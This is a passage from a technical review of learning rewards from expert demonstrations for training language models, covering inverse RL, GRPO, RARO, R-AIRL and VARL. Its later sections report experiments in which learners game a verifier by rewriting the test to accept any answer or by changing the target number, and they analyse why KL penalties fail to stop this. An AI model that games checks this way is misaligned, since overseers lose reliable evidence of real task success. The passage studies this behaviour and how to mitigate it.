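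$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. Halving the model's error halves this limit.

The limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence on the right-hand side when the model uses the wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, that bound is about 9. A divergence of 9 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of the experts' actions by a factor of thousands. The condition can also fail in simple tasks, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a nine-square grid where moving up is the best choice for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between.

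Their experiments give better evidence that the error is usually small. In three grid worlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, and the demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft landing game, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the learned reward.

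Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and blended in more and more of the copied human policy. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell gradually as the model became more like the human players.

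This test shows that a better model of people gives a better reward. The reward was least accurate when the model was closest to a perfect pilot, so the test doesn't show that the usual model is good enough. The test also relied on a policy that already imitated the players, and a developer with a new task has no equally direct way to make a model more human.

The theorems and the experiments are compatible because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether any possible reward could lead to a large error, so one contrived reward is enough to show that it could. Hong and colleagues tested a few natural biases, using rewards with only one unknown number, which could not include both a bonus of 900 and a matching penalty. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

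The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters. By that measure, rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are almost the same as rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Skalse and Abate object that these two sets of rewards rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

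A learned reward for text is less protected from errors in the model of the expert than the rewards in these experiments, because a neural network has far more than one adjustable number. These errors also matter most for rare outputs. If four percentage points of A's 80% are accidental, removing them changes the logarithm of A's share by 0.05, whereas removing four accidental points from C's 5% changes the logarithm of C's share by 1.61. A model can therefore predict experts well on average and still misjudge the unusual answers, where a check most needs to be right.

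### Modelling the bias

Researchers can try to build the bias into the model. Skalse and Abate list versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who overvalue the near future and for people who are sensitive to risk. But choosing the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues point out that if a system attributed the graduate student's behaviour to overvaluing the near future, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

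Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks where they knew the demonstrator's reward, then froze it and adjusted the reward for each new task until the output matched the demonstrations. In the other, they knew none of the rewards, so they learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

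The simulated demonstrators had various biases. Some were too confident that their moves would succeed, some were too cautious, and some could see only nearby rewards. Others gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one, or took a long detour because they knew they would be tempted. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was far larger than the gain from learning the bias, even when the researchers knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

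That result depends on the neural planners of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as planners did. The need for outside information is less likely to go away. To detect the padding habit in this way, a developer would need some prompts on which experts had carefully compared B with C, as well as a record of what they usually write. Comparing the two would reveal the habit, and the developer could then correct for it on other prompts, provided the experts have the same habit there. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

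A bias can help researchers infer what a person values if they know about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person who can go for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about those values. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a researcher who knows about the optimism learns which one the person values more. According to Skalse and Abate, the same study confirms that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

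## The learned reward as a dense training signal

A verifier gives every failed attempt the same score, so it can't show which attempt came closest to succeeding or where each one went wrong. A reward learned from demonstrations might show both. Researchers call such a reward *dense*, but they use the word for two different properties. A dense reward may distinguish between most attempts, including failed ones, which can show which failure came closest. Or it may score each step within an attempt, which can show where the attempt went wrong.

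### When every attempt fails

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The learner writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

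GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the learner, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. As Lambert explains, every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

If one answer in a group of 16 passes the verifier, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the passing answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.26. If no answer passes, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

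This happens often on hard problems. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 1%, that is 0.99¹⁶, or 85% of groups of 16. Groups of 64 reduce the share to 53% but take four times as many attempts. The share is higher when 1% is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. If one problem in ten has a pass rate of 10% and the learner never solves the others, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of 16.

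*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) recorded 800 groups of four answers during a training run on school mathematics and found that 69% gave no signal, because all four answers passed or all four failed. Doubling the group size raised the trained model's accuracy from 28% to 82%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every answer failed and a model's performance. The correlation is weaker evidence of harm, since a worse model will fail more often whatever the cause.

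The failures in such a group can be quite different. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at a programming problem, all with an advantage of zero. Four ran out of space without ever running any code, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on an algorithm with a specific flaw.

The usual remedy is to discard such groups and draw new ones, which saves computation, but the learner still learns nothing about the hard problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead starts the learner partway through a reference solution and adjusts how much of it to reveal until some attempts succeed. This method uses demonstrations without inferring a reward from them.

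A graded reward also breaks ties between failed attempts. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences. If eight failed answers score 0.51 and another eight score 0.49, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. A learned reward will therefore nearly always change the learner, but the change is an improvement only if the 0.02 difference in score reflects a real difference in quality.

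### Matching the expert's next step

A reward can be dense in both senses without a classifier. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) splits each expert solution into steps. The learner sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons, and then writes the next step. Its reward is the textual similarity between that step and the expert's, $2M/T$, where $M$ is the length of the matching passages and $T$ is the combined length of both texts. The reasoning isn't scored, so the learner can reach the step in its own way.

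The expert solutions came from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that had solved 1,000 difficult mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions made a 7-billion-parameter model worse, and training with a verifier helped only slightly. The similarity reward helped much more, and following it with verifier training gave the best results. This is good evidence that graded feedback can help a small model start learning from problems it almost never solves.

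The similarity measure is crude. If the expert wrote "x = 12", a character-by-character comparison gives "x = 13" a score of 0.83 but the equally correct "12 = x" only 0.5. The learner also always continues from the expert's steps. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools in a similar way, presents this as an advantage because early errors can't spoil later steps. But like behaviour cloning, this training gives the model no practice in continuing from its own errors.

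### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a method that has the learner write whole answers and infers the reward with a second role, a critic. It needs only questions and expert answers, not the experts' reasoning.

The derivation starts from a standard aim, maximum likelihood, which is to give the experts' answers the highest possible probability. A model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different chains of reasoning $z$, so

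$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z \mid q).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it covers every text the model might write on the way. Cai and colleagues therefore look for a reward $r(a,q)$ that would lead a trained learner to give the experts' answers a high probability. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a given reward is

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}}{Z(q)},$$

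where $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the training objective can be rearranged into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when the two policies are equal. The logarithm of $\pi^*$ contains $r/\beta$ minus $\log Z$, and differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters φ gives

$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}[\nabla_\phi r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla_\phi r]\Bigr).$$

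This is the maximum entropy IRL gradient, with the reference policy in place of a uniform one. Like GAIL, RARO uses the current learner instead of the fully trained $\pi^*$.

The reward is the probability that the critic, a language model that reasons before it decides, labels an answer "expert". The gradient raises this probability for expert answers and lowers it for the learner's, which is the same as training the critic by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct label. The learner receives a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can therefore train both the critic and the learner, and RARO uses a single language model for the two roles.

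This version was unstable. As the learner improves, a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess, and the learner's rewards become random. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic an expert answer and a learner answer to the same question, in unknown order, and let it choose one as the expert's or declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for choosing the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives the higher expected reward whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The learner receives 1 if the critic chooses its answer and 0.6 for a tie. An answer as good as the expert's can then receive a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. The maximum likelihood derivation covers only the critic that judges single answers, so the support for the pairwise version comes from its experimental results.

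Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit them.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Training with a verifier |
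|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against expert poems, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

RARO also beat every other verifier-free method tested. On DeepMath at the 7B size, the best of these methods reached 49.3% by rewarding the learner for reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%. The RARO-trained model tried one combination after another and checked each, which it could not have learned from the demonstrations because they contained only final answers.

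Removing parts of the method lowered accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model. It fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers, to 35.9% when it didn't reason first, and to 38.6% without the tie option. The last drop is close to the statistical error.

### An answer key among the demonstrations

The mathematical results are less general than they look. DeepMath comes with worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues discarded them and used only the correct final answers as demonstrations. The critic is instructed to determine which of two answers is correct. In one published example, it works through a double integral and picks the answer that matches its own. In effect, RARO trains a model to check answers, using the known correct answer hidden in each pair. A verifier compares each answer directly with that known answer, so the 8.7-point drop from 66.2% to 57.5% comes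 from replacing an exact comparison with a learned one.

The Countdown results also don't show that RARO can make training work where a verifier gives too little signal. The untrained model solved 2% of the puzzles, so at first all 16 answers would be wrong in about 72% of its groups. Verifier training still reached 57.7%, in fewer steps than RARO needed. The remaining groups apparently gave enough signal to start with, and the share of all-fail groups shrinks as the pass rate rises. RARO can also produce all-fail groups, because a critic that recognizes the expert's answer every time gives all 16 of the learner's answers a reward of zero.

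Poetry is the best test of learning from demonstrations alone, since a prompt for a poem has no correct answer. RARO's poems beat the experts' 25% of the time, four times as often as poems from supervised fine-tuning. That is still well below the 50% expected of poems as good as the experts'. GPT-5 was also the judge, and its preferences may differ from those of poets or readers. During training on poetry, the learner's rewards and validation scores fluctuated but trended upwards.

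### A score for every token

RARO scores whole answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to score the reasoning as well. Their method, R-AIRL, replaces a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number per token. The resulting classifier estimates, at each token, the probability D that the text so far belongs to a sound piece of reasoning. The reward is the log-odds of D, as in AIRL.

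Fanconi and colleagues train the classifier with two kinds of positive examples: expert traces (written-out reasoning with a final answer) and learner traces that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negative examples are learner traces that reach a different answer and expert traces that the researchers have deliberately corrupted. For school mathematics, they flip plus and minus signs, change numbers, or swap the final answer with an intermediate result. For the other subjects, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. A classifier trained only to separate expert texts from the learner's could succeed by recognizing the experts' style. Corrupted traces keep that style, so style alone can't show that they are wrong.

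The experiments use three reward densities. The sparse version trains and uses the score only at the last token, the interval version at every fifteenth token, and the dense version at every token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects).

| Test and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Training with a verifier |
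|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 57.1% |

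Across all three tests, including one on medical questions, the best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine settings. The large gains were all on GSM8K. On the other two tests, its leads were about 2.5 points or less, which is within the margin of error.

The sparse reward was the best of the three in seven of the nine settings, so more detailed scores usually made training worse. Fanconi and colleagues blame misclassified tokens, which make the learner's reward noisy. The labels add to the noise because every token in a trace gets the same one. If the first mistake in a trace comes near the end, all the sound steps before it still count as negative examples.

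R-AIRL's results may also suffer from how it uses the scores. It averages them over the answer and gives every token the same advantage, so even the dense version doesn't reward individual steps. Suppose a 200-token answer goes wrong ten tokens from the end, and the classifier correctly gives −2 to each of the last ten tokens and 2 to each of the others. The average is 1.8, barely below the 2.0 of a perfect answer, while the sparse reward for the same answer is −2. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that credits steps separately by giving each token the sum of the standardized rewards of the steps that end at or after it. R-AIRL's poor dense results are therefore evidence against averaging noisy scores, but they don't show whether crediting each step separately would have helped.

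During training on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy on test questions did not. The classifier's accuracy also fell towards 50%, which in GAIL would mean that the learner had matched the experts. Fanconi and colleagues call this decoupling and saw it more often with the denser rewards. They could detect it because they knew the correct answers, whereas a developer with demonstrations but no answers would see only the reward rising. The researchers also used correctness on validation questions to choose which saved copy of each model to keep, so the 38.4% comes from the best copy of that run.

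### Finding errors and choosing answers

The token scores are more useful for locating mistakes than for training. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, inserted one error into each and looked for the sharpest drop in the dense reward. With the Llama classifier, this drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. The inserted errors were changed operators and numbers, the same kinds of error as in the classifier's training data, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier would find an unfamiliar mistake such as a misread question.

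Developers can also use the reward after training to choose among several answers. Using it to pick one of 16 answers from the learner improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the model that had scored 38.4% after training on the dense reward. With that gain, it still scored 30 points below the model trained on the sparse reward.

Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, needs no learned reward. With 16 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model on GSM8K, voting added 15.6 points and choosing by the sparse reward added 11.3. Weighting the votes by the reward added 16.4. With only two answers, where a vote can't help much, the reward added 6.0 points and voting added 0.3. Voting can't be used for essays, because no two are identical.

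### How much of the signal is a verifier

In a further experiment with a smaller Qwen model on GSM8K, R-AIRL's training signal depended heavily on labels for agreement with the expert's final answer. A classifier trained without these labels produced a learner with 31% accuracy, and adding them raised accuracy to 56%. Adding the corrupted traces as well left accuracy between 56% and 58%, but increased the gain from using the reward to choose among finished answers from 8 points to 18.

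On GSM8K, the expert's final answer is the correct answer, so comparing the learner's answer with it is the same check a verifier makes. Fanconi and colleagues describe the labels as weak supervision that needs no verifier, which is true in that the answers come with the demonstrations. But the classifier still learns to predict a verifier's output, and the learner then trains on that prediction. Training directly on the verifier's output gave better results in all nine settings.

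The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is uneven because R-AIRL gets information about which of the learner's own attempts are right, and fine-tuning doesn't. Agreement labels also require a final answer short enough to compare. Two good patches for the same bug, or two good explanations, may have little text in common. For such work, the 31% from the classifier without agreement labels may be the more relevant figure, although it comes from one small model on one test.

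### Why the extra reward can change the goal

Potential shaping also makes a sparse reward denser, but its extra terms cancel, so it provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A classifier scores each step separately, and its scores need not cancel.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that this can happen even with a perfect classifier. Suppose it gives a reward of $R$ for every step the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the learner can finish and collect $R$. It can also step away for nothing, step back for $R$, and repeat this forever, for a return of

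$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Looping gives at least as much return as finishing when the discount factor $\gamma$ is about 0.618 or more ($\gamma \ge 1-\gamma^2$). At $\gamma = 0.9$, looping returns 4.74$R$ and finishing returns $R$. Adding a verifier's reward of 1 for reaching the goal makes finishing better only if $R$ is below about 0.27, because otherwise 4.74$R$ exceeds $R + 1$.

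If a wrong step earns $-R$ instead of zero, the loop returns $-R/(1+\gamma)$ and finishing is always better. Jena and colleagues therefore recommend using the log-odds as the reward, since it can be negative. Their proof requires the penalty for a wrong step to equal the reward for a right one, but a real classifier's scores may not meet this condition. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the loop still returns more than finishing if the penalty is less than $0.71R$.

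They also tested grid worlds where an attempt can end in more than one way. In one, opening any of four doors ends the attempt, but only the red door counts as success. Learners with an always-negative reward ended up with poor policies in these worlds, and so did learners trained with the artificial end state that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed, which looks the same whichever door the learner has opened. Learners with the log-odds reward did better.

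A language model that gets one score for a whole answer can't collect reward repeatedly by looping, but potential-based shaping can't help it either. Shaping adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. A reward that gives different scores to 16 failed answers to the same prompt therefore isn't a shaping reward, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

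A developer can limit the damage by adding only half of the classifier's D to the verifier's 0 or 1. Every answer that passes then scores at least 1, and every answer that fails scores at most 0.5. But training favors the approach with the higher average score, and that can still be one that never passes. On a problem with a 1% pass rate, serious attempts earn an average of 0.01 from the verifier. If the learner can raise D by 0.03 with answers that look more expert but never pass, it gains 0.015 and loses 0.01. The risk is greatest on the hardest problems, where serious attempts earn the least from the verifier.

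## The learned reward as a penalty on implausible outputs

If a developer already has a usable reward for a task, the classifier only needs to detect unusual ways of doing it. The existing reward specifies what the learner must achieve, and the classifier lowers the score when the learner achieves it in a way that experts don't use.

### Natural movement for animated characters

An early example comes from computer animation. It is easy to write a reward for reaching a target, but nobody has a good formula for moving naturally on the way there. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, kept the simple task reward and trained a classifier to tell real motion clips from the movements of a simulated character. They call this classifier an adversarial motion prior. At each step the character receives

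$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{style}},$$

with the same weights for every task.

The clips record poses but not the forces that produced them, so the classifier classifies pairs of successive poses instead of states and actions. Its inputs are body speed, joint angles, and the positions of the hands and feet. They include nothing about the target, so the classifier scores only how the character moves. The same classifier can therefore be used for several tasks, and a different set of clips makes the character perform the same task in a different style, such as a zombie's walk.

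Peng and colleagues train the classifier to output 1 for clips and −1 for the character, and convert its output $d$ to a style reward of $1 - 0.25(d-1)^2$, with a minimum of 0. A movement with an output of 0, halfway between the two, earns 0.75, so the penalty is mild until the movement is clearly wrong. The method worked for a humanoid, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus. The characters combined skills from separate clips, such as walking to a target and then punching it, without anyone specifying which clip to use when.

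Because the rewards are added, a character that moves perfectly but ignores its target still collects up to 0.5 at every step. This weakness did little harm in animation, where natural movement and progress towards a target rarely conflict, but it matters more when the task reward is a test that the learner can cheat.

### Multiplying the verifier by the classifier

In July 2026, Damani and colleagues applied the same division of labour to language models. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the two rewards:

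$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x).$$

$V$ is the verifier's score, either 0 or 1, and $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. The function φ extracts the part of the output that the classifier receives, such as the finished code without the reasoning before it. An output that fails the verifier scores 0 regardless of $D$.

Since $D$ has no effect on failed outputs, Damani and colleagues train the classifier only on the learner's passing outputs and the demonstrations, so it can't succeed just by spotting broken code. They train the classifier alone for the first 20 steps, and afterwards pause its training whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest outputs correctly, so that it doesn't become too accurate to be informative.

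The average reward for a prompt is the product of two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha \cdot A, \qquad A = \sum_z \pi_{\text{pass}}(z)\,D(z).$$

Here α is the pass rate, and $A$ is the average of $D$ over the learner's passing outputs. (Damani and colleagues write $A$ as an average over all outputs, but the product is exact only if the average covers the passing ones.) With the best possible classifier, $A$ becomes

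$$A = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_z \frac{\bigl(\rho(z)-\pi_{\text{pass}}(z)\bigr)^2}{\rho(z)+\pi_{\text{pass}}(z)},$$

where ρ(z) is the share of demonstrations with features $z$. The sum is a standard measure of distance, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. $A$ is therefore a measure of closeness that reaches its maximum of one half when the learner's passing outputs have the same mix of features as the demonstrations.

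Suppose 90% of expert bug fixes are small edits and 10% are rewrites, while the learner's passing fixes are 30% small edits and 70% rewrites. The best classifier scores a small edit 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 and a rewrite 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, so $A$, the average score of the learner's passing fixes, is 0.31. If 60% of the learner's fixes pass, its average reward is 0.19. If it matched the experts' mix at the same pass rate, it would earn 0.30.

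The table shows why the plain probability suits this product better than the other formulas for turning $D$ into a reward.

| Reward for a passing fix | Small edit | Rewrite | Learner's average | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.10 | −1.95 | −1.03 | None |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.13 | 0.51 | None |
| Square root of the odds | 1.73 | 0.38 | 0.78 | None |
| D | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 1 |

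The log-odds average is negative unless the learner already matches the experts, so multiplying it by a higher pass rate lowers the reward. A rewrite that passes would score −1.95 and a broken patch 0, so the learner would get a higher reward for failing. The next two formulas are always positive but have no upper limit, so a single output with $D$ close to 1 can dominate an update. Of the four formulas, only $D$ is never negative and has an upper limit.

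Damani and colleagues describe the product as putting correctness first. A failed output does earn nothing, but a learner with a higher pass rate can still have a lower average reward. A learner that passes 90% of the time, always with rewrites, has an $A$ of 0.09 and an average reward of 0.08. A learner that matches the experts' mix but passes only 30% of the time has an average reward of 0.15.

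### Bug fixes

In the first experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 22,000 faulty Python programs from coding competitions, each with tests and a human fix. They compared VARL with supervised fine-tuning on the human fixes and with reinforcement learning on either the verifier or the classifier alone. They tested on 500 programs for other problems.

The two methods that used the verifier reached the highest accuracy, with VARL raising it from 50% to 65%. The model trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. VARL's edits had nearly the same size distribution as the human edits. Fine-tuning and the classifier alone also produced small edits, but neither improved accuracy much.

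One program in the test had two faults. It stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used a bitwise operator where it needed the exponentiation operator. The fine-tuned model corrected only the second fault, so the program still crashed. The verifier-trained model replaced the program with a different one, which was wrong. VARL's model corrected both faults and left the rest of the program unchanged.

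If the classifier had learned to recognize correct code, its reward alone would have worked as a verifier and raised accuracy. The size of an edit is visible in every human fix, but whether the edit is correct depends on how the program runs. The experiment measured only test results and edit size, so it doesn't show whether a maintainer would accept more of VARL's patches.

### Stories, and a classifier that measured length

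The second experiment had no true verifier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote stories for prompts from Reddit, and another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged whether each story was better than a human's story for the same prompt. This verdict replaced the test result. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions.

VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but it produced the least varied stories and the furthest from the human mix across 15 features such as genre, pacing and type of ending. More than half of these stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix. The classifier alone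 raised the win rate only slightly, and fine-tuning lowered it.

Gemini first summarized each story under five headings, and the classifier compared only the summaries. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the learner's stories then swung up and down during training, and the learner won fewer of the judge's comparisons. Once a classifier can tell two collections of stories apart by an easy feature such as length, it gains nothing from learning subtler differences.

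Summaries remove that shortcut, but a fault that the summary omits can't lower the score. The summary instructions also asked Gemini to point out plot holes, contradictions and clichés, so some of VARL's improvement may come from Gemini's criticism and not from the human examples alone.

### A test that the learner can rewrite

The third experiment used a verifier with a deliberate flaw. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file for its solution and a file containing the test, and returns both, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by changing the test to accept every answer. A second, hidden check runs the original test to show which it did.

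A flaw of this kind is more dangerous than random verifier errors, which mostly slow learning down, because the learner can trigger it repeatedly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the learner can trigger the error.

Damani and colleagues took their demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the test in a tenth of them. Khalifa and colleagues found that a much smaller share, 1.2%, was enough for several models to start gaming the test in later reinforcement learning. Almost none of these models did so without such demonstrations.

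Reinforcement learning on the flawed test alone produced a model that stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy achieved by training on the hidden check, and gamed the test in about 1% of attempts. Gaming appeared around the thirtieth training step but soon declined. Damani and colleagues suggest that once gaming became common, the retrained classifier classified it as typical of the learner. A later section examines this defence.

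The formula for the best classifier explains only part of this. If the learner games 90% of its passing answers, a gamed answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9. But if the learner games only 1%, a gamed answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91, because most of the gamed answers the classifier sees are then demonstrations. A learner that imitated the demonstrations perfectly would game the test a tenth of the time. VARL may have done better because half of the learner outputs used to train its classifier come from a store of everything that has passed so far, including the gamed answers from the early surge. Those old answers could keep the score for gaming low after the learner has stopped.

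The result has two further limits. First, a model can also cheat by changing the target number in its solution file, and Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model used here, did this when trained without demonstrations. Damani and colleagues run the learner's solution file against the original test, which might not catch this change. Second, gaming is unusually easy to detect in this task because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, a simple comparison of the files before and after reveals it. When they removed the gamed demonstrations before training a larger model, gaming stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the best result of any remedy they tried.

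### Why the KL penalty missed the gaming

The usual safeguard is fine-tuning on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code with penalty weights β of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the learner gamed the test in more than 96% of attempts at each weight. In story writing, a heavier KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but reduced the gain in wins, and even the heaviest penalty did not bring them as close as VARL did.

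They attribute this to the penalty applying to individual tokens, while gaming is a property of the whole answer. A gamed answer can copy almost everything the fine-tuned model would have written. Suppose the fine-tuned model begins the test's code in the normal way 99.9% of the time and with an instruction to return "true" 0.1% of the time. A learner that always begins with that instruction is penalized for one unlikely token. The penalty is β × ln(1,000), or about 0.07 at β = 0.01, and the learner gains a reward of 1.

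The penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer, so scoring whole answers with the same formula wouldn't help. The penalty measures how rare an answer was, and a good answer may have been as rare as a bad one. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that under the best policy for a KL penalty, the odds between two answers are the fine-tuned model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. A gamed pass and an honest pass both receive a reward of 1, so the odds between them stay the same. At β = 0.01, the odds of either kind of pass against an honest failure are multiplied by $e^{100}$. On a puzzle that the fine-tuned model solves once in 10,000 attempts and games once in 1,000, the best policy therefore games the test 91% of the time and almost never fails. β would have to exceed about 0.15 to make gaming unattractive,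 but then the learner would hardly learn to solve the puzzle either.

The penalty has a further weakness in tasks with many steps, where a small change in actions can lead to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in the states the learner visits and the actions it takes there, which they estimate with a classifier. In all their test environments, including traffic control and blood sugar regulation, this achieved higher true reward than a penalty on action probabilities. When a whole answer is a single action, the two penalties cover the same distribution, so this advantage disappears.

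Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the learner for its distance from a base policy, which limits how much the learner can improve. Suppose the observed reward is 0 for the base policy, 5 for the intended behaviour and 20 for gaming, and the last two are at distances 1 and 2 from the base policy. The intended behaviour beats the base policy only if the penalty weight is below 5, and beats gaming only if the weight is above 15, so no weight makes the intended behaviour score highest. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested for this problem in four small grid worlds. With a KL penalty on the states and actions visited, two of them had no suitable weight in any of ten runs.

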